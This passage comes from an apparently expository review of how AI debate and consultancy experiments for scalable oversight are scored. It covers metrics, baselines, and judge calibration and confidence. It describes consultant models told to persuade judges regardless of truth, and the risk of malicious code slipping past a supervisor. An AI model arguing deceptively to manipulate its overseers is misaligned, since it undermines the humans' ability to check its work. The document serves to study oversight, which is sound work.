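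The two probabilities come from different sessions, so they need not add up to 1. They must add up to 1 in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, because switching the AI's side also switches the opponent's and leaves the transcript the same. The ASD then carries the same information as the judge's own score.

The logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so in their experiments the researchers used a version based on the Brier score, which penalises squared errors. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>true</sub> − *p*<sub>false</sub>), which has a maximum of 2.

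Researchers tested several protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The arguing models were stronger than the judge, and some had a calculator that the judge lacked.

| What the judge gets | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Only the question and answers | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, with questions from the judge | 0.28 to 0.37 |

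The ranges cover sessions of two and four turns and different speaking orders, neither of which made a significant difference. Debate gave the judge a modest advantage over no help. The unaided judge's ASD of 1.24 means it gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%, and the best debate result corresponds to about 86%.

Consultancy scored very low, far below the condition in which the judge read one argument and asked nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. But the prompts also differed. The consultant was told that it didn't matter whether its arguments were correct and that its sole goal was to convince the judge, while the prompt for single arguments included no such permission. This difference may explain some of the gap.

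The researchers also say that earlier studies were wrong to compare debate with consultancy by judge accuracy. This criticism is strongest when consultants choose their sides. But when half of the consultants are honest and the judge picks an answer without giving a probability, the Brier version of the ASD is accuracy on another scale (4 × accuracy − 2). The human sessions of Michael and colleagues would score 1.36 for debate and 0.96 for consultancy, the same order as their accuracies of 84% and 74%.

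The logarithmic version can differ from accuracy, but not always in a helpful way. A judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and a very sceptical one with 0.3 and 0.1 both give the true answer an average probability of 60% across the two runs, but the ASD is 0.29 for the first and 1.10 for the second. The sceptical judge gives a much stronger relative reward for honesty while disbelieving most true answers. A measure of incentives alone does not show whether the judge ends up with useful beliefs, so the researchers report a separate judge score.

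Like accuracy, the ASD depends on how well the models lie, and it is also an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest later work should also look at the worst cases, since a single piece of malicious code that gets past a supervisor could cause a disaster.

### Unbalanced classes and macro-F1

When a model chooses its own answer, correct and incorrect answers are no longer equally common, so a judge can seem accurate without evaluating them. For example, if a proposer's solutions are right 60.8% of the time and the judge approves all of them, the judge's accuracy is 60.8%.

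Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 to avoid rewarding such a judge. The F1 score for a class of solutions, such as the incorrect ones, is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

where hits are solutions the judge rightly puts in the class, misses are members of the class that the judge leaves out, and false alarms are solutions the judge wrongly puts in it. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two classes. For the judge who always approves:

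- For correct solutions, hits are 0.608, misses are 0 and false alarms are 0.392, so F1 = 1.216 / 1.608 = 0.756.
- For incorrect solutions, there are no hits, so F1 = 0.
- Macro-F1 = (0.756 + 0) / 2 = 0.378.

The team gave this example in an online discussion of its paper, as a description of Opus 4.5 judging consultancies by Opus 4.6. The published error rates are less extreme. They correspond to 119 puzzles, of which the proposer solved 72, and the real judge did reject some of the wrong solutions:

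| Measure | Judge who always approves | Opus 4.5, consultancy | Opus 4.5, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.8% | 70% | 81% |
| Correct solutions approved | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Wrong solutions rejected | 0% | 30% | 53% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 63% | 76% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.378 | 0.615 | 0.773 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the two rates above it. Debate scores 11 points higher on accuracy, 13 on balanced accuracy, 16 on macro-F1 and 23 on the share of wrong solutions rejected. The apparent size of its advantage therefore depends on which measure is reported.

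Error rates need a stated denominator for the same reason. Elasky and colleagues report that wrongful approvals fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, measured as a share of all sessions. For the Opus pairing, wrongful approvals fell from 28% to 18% of all sessions, or from 70% to 47% of the wrong solutions.

### The objection to macro-F1

In the same online discussion, a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might favour debate unfairly. Judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy, and macro-F1 gives a lower score to judges who lean towards one verdict, even if they are no worse than other judges at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

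When a judge guesses at random, its F1 score depends on how often it guesses "correct". If half the solutions are correct and the judge guesses "correct" for a share *g* of them, F1 is *g* / (*g* + 0.5) for correct solutions and (1 − *g*) / (1.5 − *g*) for incorrect ones.

- If *g* is 50%, both scores are 0.50, so macro-F1 is 0.50.
- If *g* is 90%, the scores are 0.64 and 0.17, so macro-F1 is about 0.40.

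Both judges are guessing, and both are right half the time, but one appears 10 points better. (The commenter put the second judge at 0.18, which is roughly the score for incorrect solutions alone.)

The commenter preferred plain accuracy, which earlier studies could use because they assigned sides evenly. The team replied that its proposers were right 55% to 78% of the time, so accuracy would reward consultancy's tendency to agree. But the team accepted that macro-F1 depends on how often a judge says "correct", and checked whether this explained the results.

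For the largest Qwen pairing on programming problems, judges said "correct" 79.0% of the time in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Judges who guessed at random but said "correct" at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487. The difference in rates would therefore account for a gain of about 0.01, compared with debate's measured gain of 0.14.

The objection to the original measure was valid, but the finding held when the team recalculated the gains using balanced accuracy. The gains were 13.1 to 14.3 points in the three pairings where debate had helped. The changes in the other two, 1.1 and −0.7 points, were not significant.

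### Balanced accuracy and separate error rates

Balanced accuracy avoids the commenter's problem. A judge who says "correct" at random a share *g* of the time approves that share of correct solutions and rejects 1 − *g* of the wrong ones, so the average is always 50%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing model judges. It is a rescaled version of an older statistic, Youden's J:

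- *J* = share of correct solutions approved − share of wrong solutions approved
- balanced accuracy = (*J* + 1) / 2

Suppose a developer uses a judge with a *J* of 0.5 to compare two models. If one model's solutions are right 20 points more often than the other's, the judge's approval rates for the two models will differ by 10 points. With plain verdicts, *J* is half the Brier version of the agent score difference, with *p*<sub>true</sub> and *p*<sub>false</sub> as the two approval rates.

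Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges to see which measure best identified the judge that would rank models correctly. Choosing by balanced accuracy found that judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. The judges' error rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 100%, which made many of them worse than a coin toss. The differences between the measures might be smaller among judges that a developer would seriously consider.

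Kenton and colleagues used another alternative, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions the judge approves, and *TN* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong and correct solutions it rejects. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is steadier than accuracy when the share of correct solutions changes, as it does during training. For example, suppose a judge approves 90% of correct solutions and rejects 60% of wrong ones. As the share of correct solutions rises from 50% to 70%, the judge's accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, even though the judge has not improved. The MCC barely moves, from 0.52 to 0.53, and balanced accuracy stays at 75%.

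Which of two judges is better depends on how much each kind of error matters, and no single metric can determine that. In one example from Collot and colleagues, two judges look for 83 rule violations among 1,000 responses. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), but B has the higher accuracy and macro-F1. Collot and colleagues call A the better judge, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a company whose staff must investigate every alarm might still prefer B.

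In training, approving a wrong solution does more harm than rejecting a correct one, which only withholds a reward, as Elasky and colleagues point out. A developer concerned about this needs to know how often the judge approves wrong solutions, separately from its overall accuracy. If the Opus 4.5 judge kept its error rates from debate and the proposer were right 90% of the time, the judge would be 94% accurate but would still approve 47% of the proposer's wrong solutions.

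## What accuracy is compared with

A judge who is right 88% of the time after a debate may have learned a lot from it, or may have known most of the answers already. To find out which, researchers compare the judge's accuracy with one or more reference points.

| Reference point | What the judge has to go on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing | Is the judge doing better than guessing? |
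| Naive judge | The question and answers, but not the hidden source | How much does the judge learn from the debaters? |
| Direct answering | The same material as the debaters | Would the judge do as well without a debate? |
| Prior belief | Whatever the judge thought before the debate | Which judges change their minds, and are they right to? |
| Consultancy | One adviser's case | Does an opposing debater help? |
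| Expert judge | The full source | How much does the judge lose by relying on debaters? |

A naive judge and a judge answering directly both answer without debaters. The naive judge doesn't have the evidence, so debate should beat this baseline easily. A judge answering directly is harder to beat because it has all the evidence and may lack only ability.

Whether debate appears to help a judge can depend on the baseline. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, picked the right statement about 85% of the time before it had any help, 79% after a debate and 77% after a consultancy. Comparing only debate with consultancy would show a slight advantage for debate, but not that the judge was more accurate before either.

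### How much of the gap debate closes

When a study has both a naive judge and an expert judge, researchers can work out how far debate moves the judge from one towards the other. Khan and colleagues call this the **performance gap recovered**:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

A value of 0% means that the protocol was no better than no help, and 100% means that it was as good as reading the source. These are the results for their hidden stories:

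| Judges | Naive | Consultancy | Debate | Expert | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 13% | 62% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (estimate) | 62% | 97% |

For model judges, the calculation for debate is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%. The researchers found a similar figure, about 60%, on a larger set of 400 questions.

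The 97% for people is much less reliable, because Khan and colleagues never asked human judges to answer with the full story. They took the 89% from the original QuALITY paper, which reports it for HARD questions in general. They used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so they expected people with the story to score higher than 89%. Debate would have closed 80% of the gap if the true figure were 95%, and 70% if it were 100%.

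The naive figure for people also has a weakness, because it comes from a separate experiment on 24 questions, not from the 47 questions in the final test. An error in it could change the raw gain of 28 points a lot, but would barely change the share of the gap between naive and expert accuracy that debate closed. If naive accuracy had been 50% or 70% instead of 60%, debate would still have closed 95% to 97% of that gap, because its accuracy was so close to the expert figure.

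The ratio becomes unstable when the gap between the naive and expert judges is small. An error of 3 points in the accuracy under debate moves the ratio by about 7 percentage points when the gap is 44.5 points, by 10 when the gap is 29, and by 60 when the gap is only 5. With a gap of 29, three extra points for the human judges would have put the ratio at 107%, meaning that judges who hadn't read the story would have scored higher than judges who had.

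The gap is often small when judges already know a lot. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. The study had no expert baseline, so the size of the gap depends on what we assume was the best possible score on its statements. If that score was 100%, debate closed 37% of the gap. If wrong labels had lowered it to 92%, debate closed 78%. The judge improved by 5.6 points either way, so a study that reports the share of the gap closed should also report the accuracies used to calculate it.

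### Direct answering on nine tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison between debate and direct answering, in which the judge answers alone. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave the judge two possible answers to each question. In three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In the other six, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text datasets on subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and one had questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters, and four models each served as judge. The table compares the judges' accuracy with debate and with direct answering.

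| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | All text visible | Images visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (strongest) | Better | Worse | No significant difference (*p* = 0.11) |

On the hidden-article tasks, direct answering is a naive baseline, and three of the four judges beat it with debate. In the expert baseline, the judge was given the article. Every judge, including the weakest, did better with the article than with a debate. Debate is therefore useful only when the source is unavailable, or too long or difficult for the supervisor to read.

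When everyone could see the same material, the results were mixed. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, so it had little to learn from them. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are therefore the best stand-ins for a supervisor who is weaker than the debaters but can follow them. Debate gave these two judges a small benefit or none.

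Khan and colleagues had seen a similar result in preliminary work, where Claude 2 answered the academic questions in MMLU no more accurately after judging a debate between GPT-4 debaters than it did on its own.

One possible explanation is that models have had far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. Developers often use question-answering benchmarks to choose their training methods, and users mostly ask models direct questions. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this favours direct answering, and suggest training judges on debates before comparing it with debate again. Until someone does this, the results show only how well current models judge without that training, and they might judge better with it.

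How well a model answers directly also depends on the prompt. Kenton and colleagues used a plain prompt with no worked examples. Khan and colleagues, in their tests without a hidden source, compared debate with the best result from several prompting methods, including worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. This is a tougher standard, and choosing the best result afterwards makes it tougher still, because that result may be partly due to luck.

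Direct answering is harder to interpret when the task has no list of answers to choose from. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the abstract puzzles by itself. The puzzles were clearly hard for it, but that figure isn't comparable with its accuracy in a debate, where it only has to say whether a proposed solution is correct and random guessing would be right half the time. The fair baseline, which the study included, is a judge that sees only the proposed solution.

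### The judge's own earlier belief

Researchers can also ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate. They can then count how many judges switched to the right answer and how many switched to the wrong one, which they can't do with a separate naive group. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

Carro and colleagues used this method and tried to have about half the judges start with a wrong general belief about the topic. They wrote their statements so that this belief would make the false one more tempting. For example, a judge who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft has little reason to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative, that the government funded early research and then gave up, fits that belief much better.

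A balanced group starts with about as many judges who are right as wrong, so debate can raise or lower accuracy substantially. If nearly all the judges started out right, for example, debate could correct only a few of them.

Human judges' accuracy rose 16 points after debate (41.3% to 57.6%, *p* = .028) and did not rise after consultancy. The gain probably overstates the effect of debate, because the debate group started about 10 points less accurate on the specific statements, even though the groups were balanced on the judges' general beliefs. When people are mostly guessing, a group that happens to guess badly the first time will tend to do better the second time, even if it has learned nothing.

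Two other groups in the same experiment help to check this. They also answered before and after reading a debate, and only then discussed the question with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups combined, using group sizes inferred from the percentages, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of about 10 points is therefore a better estimate than 16, and it is close to the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy.

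*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used a similar design with claims about COVID-19. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics, who together judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

In this experiment, a person's general outlook was a weak predictor of their accuracy on the claims. Before the debates, the mainstream group was right 64% of the time and the sceptics 62%. Someone who believes that masks work may, for example, wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The experiment balanced the judges by outlook, but most of them were right before the debates began.

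This makes it hard to compare the 7-point gain in the COVID-19 study with the gains found by Carro and colleagues. If a share *p* of judges start out right, and debate corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and misleads a share *m* of the right ones, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pm*

For the mainstream judges in the COVID-19 study, the published figures imply that debate corrected 43% of the wrong answers and misled judges on 13% of the right ones. If those two rates stayed the same, the change in accuracy would depend heavily on where the judges started:

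| Judges right before the debate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 41% | +20 points |
| 50% | +15 points |
| 64% (as observed) | +7 points |
| 76% | 0 points |
| 85% | −5 points |

In practice, the rates would change, because judges who know more are probably harder to mislead. Even so, a study can get a larger gain just by recruiting more people who start out wrong. Final accuracy isn't comparable either, since judges who start at 41% must improve more to reach the same level. Comparing the two rates themselves is more useful.

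In the COVID-19 study, consultancy corrected 42% of mainstream judges' initially wrong answers, almost the same share as debate. But it misled them on 36% of the answers they initially had right, nearly three times the share for debate. Debate helped these judges mainly by misleading them less often when they were already correct. Among the sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between the two protocols was 5 points, compared with 15 for the mainstream group, and was not significant.

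Balancing beliefs is less convincing with model judges. Carro and colleagues created "wrong" models by instructing them to hold a false general belief, even though the models often had the correct information. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely moved, from 52% to 51%, but judges assigned the true belief rose from 91% to 93% while those assigned the false one fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers told the model to keep its assigned view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model handles those conflicting instructions.

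### How the judge's ability moves the baseline

A more capable judge needs less help, so the measured benefit of the same debate can be large with one judge and close to zero with a stronger one. When Elasky and colleagues gave their programming debates to a stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 macro-F1 because the consultancy score rose. The scores of judges who saw only the solution help explain this.

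| What the judge sees | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The solution alone | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

As the first row shows, most of the change comes from the larger model's ability to classify the solutions well without reading any arguments. The proposer's defence added almost nothing to its accuracy. Debate's remaining lead is small but statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.058.

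Accuracy with debate itself hardly improved, probably because the critic's ability limited it. In the three pairings of models where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's verdict scored within 3 points of the critic. A better judge therefore matches the critic's accuracy but doesn't exceed it by much.

When the source is hidden from the judge, a stronger judge can instead widen debate's lead over consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that better model judges were more accurate in debates but hardly more accurate in consultancies. This is probably because a strong judge can find a bug in a program it can see, but can't find a passage in a story that only the consultant has read.

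Judges can also be too weak to benefit from debate. When Carro and colleagues used the small open model Gemma 3 4B as a judge without assigning it a belief, its accuracy fell from 72% before the debate to 48% after it, about the same as guessing. They suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. However, they didn't vary the difference in ability directly, and human judges, who probably had the most to learn, did benefit from the debates.

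The judge's ability can determine which of two protocols looks better. Jiang and colleagues compared debate with disagreement resolution, their alternative in which the two models may change their answers. For one pair of models, they ranked three judges on each dataset by how well each judge answered the questions alone. With the weakest group of judges, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points more accurate on average, but with the two stronger groups, debate was more accurate by 3.7 and 2.8 points.

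This pattern fits how the judges behaved. In disagreement resolution, the two models nearly always agreed in the end, and GPT-4o mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the two models, and a better judge could change little. In debate, the judge always has to choose between two answers, so the judge's ability matters more.

The ranking of the judges is uncertain, though. On one dataset, GPQA, Gemma 3 4B got only two more of the 126 questions right than GPT-4o mini when answering alone, yet it gained 15.9 points from disagreement resolution, while GPT-4o mini gained 3.6. How well a judge answers questions alone may be a poor predictor of how well it can judge a debate.

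The same study shows how much the choice of baseline can change a conclusion. These are the averages across both pairs of models and all three datasets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the two models' answers | 50% |
| Two consultants who don't see each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

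Debate scored 30 points higher than the judge alone. But the judge alone had to choose from the full list of answers, while the debate narrowed the choice to two, one of which was always correct. Choosing between those two at random would have been as accurate as judging the debate. Even disagreement resolution scored slightly below a rule of always trusting the stronger model, although it beat that rule with one of the two pairs (67.6% against 64.9%). A supervisor might not know in advance which model is stronger, but in this study the same model in each pair was stronger on all three datasets.

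## Confidence, calibration and scoring rules

Two judges who are both right in 84% of debates can differ in how useful they are to a supervisor. If one is right 95% of the time when sure and 60% of the time when unsure, the supervisor can accept the verdicts that judge is sure of and send the rest to an expert. If the other judge sounds equally sure of everything, the supervisor must either recheck every verdict or accept that about one in six is wrong.

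Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities partly because some debates may end in a stalemate, with arguments too complex for the judge to assess. A judge who finishes near 50% has at least not endorsed a falsehood, and the supervisor can leave the question open. This works only if the judge has good **calibration**, meaning that verdicts given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

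### A score that rewards honest probabilities

A badly chosen reward can lead judges to overstate their confidence. Suppose a study pays judges in proportion to the probability they give the correct answer. A judge who is 80% sure would earn 0.68 on average by saying 80%, but 0.80 by saying 100%.

Michael and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead:

judge score = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*

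Here *p* is the final probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge scores −0.07 for assigning 95% to the correct answer, −1 for assigning 50%, and −4.32 for assigning 5%.

To see why honesty pays, suppose a judge believes an answer with probability *q* but reports *r*. The expected score, leaving out the penalty, is

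*q* log<sub>2</sub>(*r*) + (1 − *q*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *r*)

The slope of this expression is proportional to *q*/*r* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is below *q*, zero when they are equal and negative when *r* is above *q*. The expected score is therefore highest only when the judge reports honestly, and a rule with this property is called **strictly proper**. A judge who is 80% sure expects a score of −0.72 for reporting 80%, −0.92 for reporting 95% and −0.85 for reporting 60%. The round penalty doesn't depend on *r*, so it doesn't change the best report.

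A leaderboard ranked the judges by average score, but their scores did not affect their pay. Debaters had a leaderboard too, based on the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to their answer. Their scores included no penalty for length, because a penalty would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

The researchers set the penalty for each round at 0.05 by considering a judge who is 90% sure. If the judge stops, the expected score is 0.9 log<sub>2</sub>(0.9) + 0.1 log<sub>2</sub>(0.1), or −0.469. At 92% it would be −0.402, a gain of 0.067, which is more than the penalty. At 91% the gain would be only 0.033. Another round therefore improves the expected score, after the penalty, if it will raise the judge's confidence by about 2 percentage points.

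This calculation makes continuing look more attractive than it usually is. A judge who knows that the next round will raise their confidence to 92% should already be 92% sure. Normally, a judge expects the round to change their confidence but can't predict the direction. If a rise and an equal fall are equally likely, a judge at 90% needs to expect a move of about 7.5 points for the round to be worthwhile, and a judge at 50% needs to expect a move of about 13 points. Some judges who stopped early may have been following the scoring rule sensibly.

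### How 74% accuracy can score worse than a coin flip

A judge who reports 50% immediately scores −1. Only human debate beat that score:

| Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Score without the penalty, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | −0.76 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | −1.01 |
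| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | −0.95 |

GPT-4 consultancy scored below −1 because of the penalty, but human consultancy would have scored slightly below −1 even without it. Confident mistakes caused the rest of its shortfall. At 99% confidence, a correct verdict scores almost 1 point more than a coin flip and a wrong one scores 5.6 points less, so a judge who always claims 99% must be right 85% of the time to match a coin flip.

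The consultancy result matches that of a hypothetical judge who reports 92% confidence in every session and is right in 74% of them. This judge's average score is 0.74 log<sub>2</sub>(0.92) + 0.26 log<sub>2</sub>(0.08), or −1.04, and the penalty for four rounds lowers it to −1.24. If the judge had reported 74% every time, the average would have been −0.83 before the penalty and −1.03 after it. Real judges varied their confidence from session to session, and a judge who can tell easy questions from hard ones will do better than one who always reports 74%.

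A judge who is right 74% of the time is clearly better than a coin flip if the supervisor needs only an answer. But if the supervisor acts on the judge's stated confidence, the confident mistakes can do more harm than the correct answers do good.

### Brier score, calibration error and selective accuracy

Other studies summarise confidence differently. Suppose a judge gives these 20 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy |
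|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% |

- The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right verdict at 95% adds 0.0025 and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The average here is about 0.20, and lower is better. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.
- The **expected calibration error** (ECE) groups verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts. The gaps here are 5 and 15 points, so the ECE is 0.10.
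- **Selective accuracy** is accuracy after discarding unsure verdicts. Discarding those below 75% confidence keeps half of them (the "coverage") and raises accuracy from 75% to 80%.

The Brier score is strictly proper, like the logarithmic score, but it penalizes extreme mistakes less. A wrong verdict at 100% confidence adds 1 to the Brier total but has a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

A judge can do well on one measure of confidence and badly on another. A judge who guesses at random and always reports 50% has an expected calibration error (ECE) of about zero in a large sample, but those reports don't help the supervisor decide which verdicts to trust. If a judge overstates every confidence by 10 points, the supervisor can still use the reports to discard the least certain verdicts, even though the ECE is poor.

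The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Khan and colleagues found lower Brier scores in debate than in consultancy, and took this as a sign of better calibration. But suppose judges were perfectly calibrated in both protocols and always reported their average accuracy as their confidence, 88% in debate and 78% in consultancy. Their Brier scores would be 0.11 and 0.17, and the difference would come entirely from accuracy.

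### Is 0.11 really better than 0.17?

Michael and colleagues reported an ECE of 0.11 for final verdicts in human debate and 0.17 in human consultancy. Some of each figure is noise. If a calibrated judge gives 20 verdicts at 75% confidence, we expect 15 to be right, but 13 or 17 would be unsurprising, and the ECE counts either result as a 10-point error. Because it ignores the direction of each gap, lucky and unlucky bins don't cancel. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that even a perfectly calibrated model shows a positive error for this reason, and that the inflation is greatest when the true error is small.

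We can estimate the size of this effect. The study divided confidence in the favoured answer, which runs from 50% to 100%, into five bins, each 10 points wide. If 100 verdicts are spread evenly, each bin holds 20. When the true accuracy in a bin is *p*, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20), and the average gap between observed and true accuracy is about 0.8 times that.

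| Confidence in the bin | Average gap for a perfectly calibrated judge |
|---|---|
| 55% | 8.9 points |
| 65% | 8.5 points |
| 75% | 7.7 points |
| 85% | 6.4 points |
| 95% | 3.9 points |
| Average, as an ECE | 0.07 |

With these sample sizes, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06 for the 154 debates and 0.07 for the 96 consultancies. The reported errors are well above this, so judges were probably miscalibrated in both protocols.

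The difference between the protocols is less certain. Subtracting the chance levels leaves about 0.05 for debate and 0.10 for consultancy, which narrows the gap from 0.06 to between 0.04 and 0.05. This may subtract too much, because noise adds less to a large true error than to a small one. But even the full gap of 0.06 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05, so the judges may have been equally well calibrated under both protocols.

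*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the noise also depends on accuracy. In the table, the chance gap at 95% confidence is less than half the gap at 55%. A protocol that produces more verdicts that are both confident and correct therefore tends to have a lower ECE, even if its judges are no better calibrated.

Better estimators exist. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyses one that subtracts an estimate of the noise and needs far fewer samples when there are many bins. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error on held-out data, where noise in the fitted correction can't inflate it. However, a study with only 100 verdicts has little data to hold out. Brier and logarithmic scores need no bins, but they mix calibration with accuracy.

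### Why more reports are not more data

Michael and colleagues also plotted calibration using the probabilities that judges gave on every turn, which put more reports in each bin. The 154 human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and produced more than 400 reports. But each debate had only one correct answer and one judge. If a judge favours the wrong answer with 60%, then 75%, then 90% confidence, these appear in the plot as three errors, although the judge has misjudged only one debate.

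Pooling helps fill sparse bins, because a judge may report several levels of confidence before reaching a verdict. But the reports are not independent, and an analyst who treated them as if they were would expect a calibrated judge to show an ECE of about 0.035, when the correct expectation is nearly 0.06. The analyst could then mistake noise for miscalibration.

Pooling also changes what the ECE measures, because it includes judges' early reports. Judges start close to 50%, and random assignment makes each answer equally likely to be correct, so these reports are almost automatically well calibrated. GPT-4 debates had the lowest pooled ECE of the four settings, which Michael and colleagues attributed to the many reports between 50% and 60%.

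In the pooled data, judges below 90% confidence tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because even a judge who is always right would disagree with the key about 7.5% of the time.

### Discarding unsure verdicts

Khan and colleagues let human judges state any probability from 5% to 95%. In static debates, where the judge reads a finished transcript, discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%.

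A supervisor using this rule would keep 65 of every 100 verdicts, and about four of those would be wrong. Of the 35 discarded, about eight would be wrong and 27 correct. The rule removes two-thirds of the mistakes, but somebody has to find another way to settle the discarded questions, which are likely to be the harder ones.

The judges were underconfident. The discarded verdicts were right about 77% of the time, although the judges had given all of them less than 75% confidence. Judges were underconfident in both static and interactive debates. The 95% limit contributed to this, because judges who were certain and right couldn't report full confidence.

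High confidence was less informative in the study by Michael and colleagues. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. The studies differed in their debaters, judges and confidence limits, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. A confidence threshold that works in one study may not work in another, so a supervisor should choose it using separate questions with known answers.

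The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also found that more confident verdicts were more often correct. Accuracy after debate was 61.3% for all verdicts, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the highest threshold, probably between 60 and 90 of them, so the 75.0% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points.

Their judges rated confidence from 0 ("not at all confident") to 100 ("extremely confident"). These ratings are not probabilities, because a judge who is guessing between two statements might choose 0 even though the probability of being right is 50%. Researchers can use such ratings to rank verdicts, but need to convert them into probabilities before calculating a Brier score or ECE.

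The ratings also reveal a danger in consultancy:

| | Confidence before | Confidence after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 58 | 68 | 41% | 58% |
| Consultancy | 57 | 73 | 51% | 49% |

Consultancy raised people's confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate. Among people who began with a false general belief about the topic, average confidence after consultancy was 74, but only 34% chose the right statement. A supervisor who relied on their confidence would have trusted them more after the session than before.

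*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* likewise found that debate moved people's confidence towards the truth more effectively than consultancy. Carro and colleagues checked whether debate helps unsure judges most. Judges who started with low confidence gained about 4 points more accuracy than the others, but the difference was not significant.

### Confidence in model judges

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To measure GPT-4-Turbo's confidence, Khan and colleagues had it answer with the letter A or B, then rescaled the probabilities of the two letters so that they added up to 100%. If A had 60% and B had 20%, the model's confidence in A would be 75%.

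The model judged the same transcripts as people had, and it was overconfident in every protocol. When its least confident verdicts were discarded, it was still more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every level of coverage. In consultancy, even its most confident verdicts were not especially accurate.

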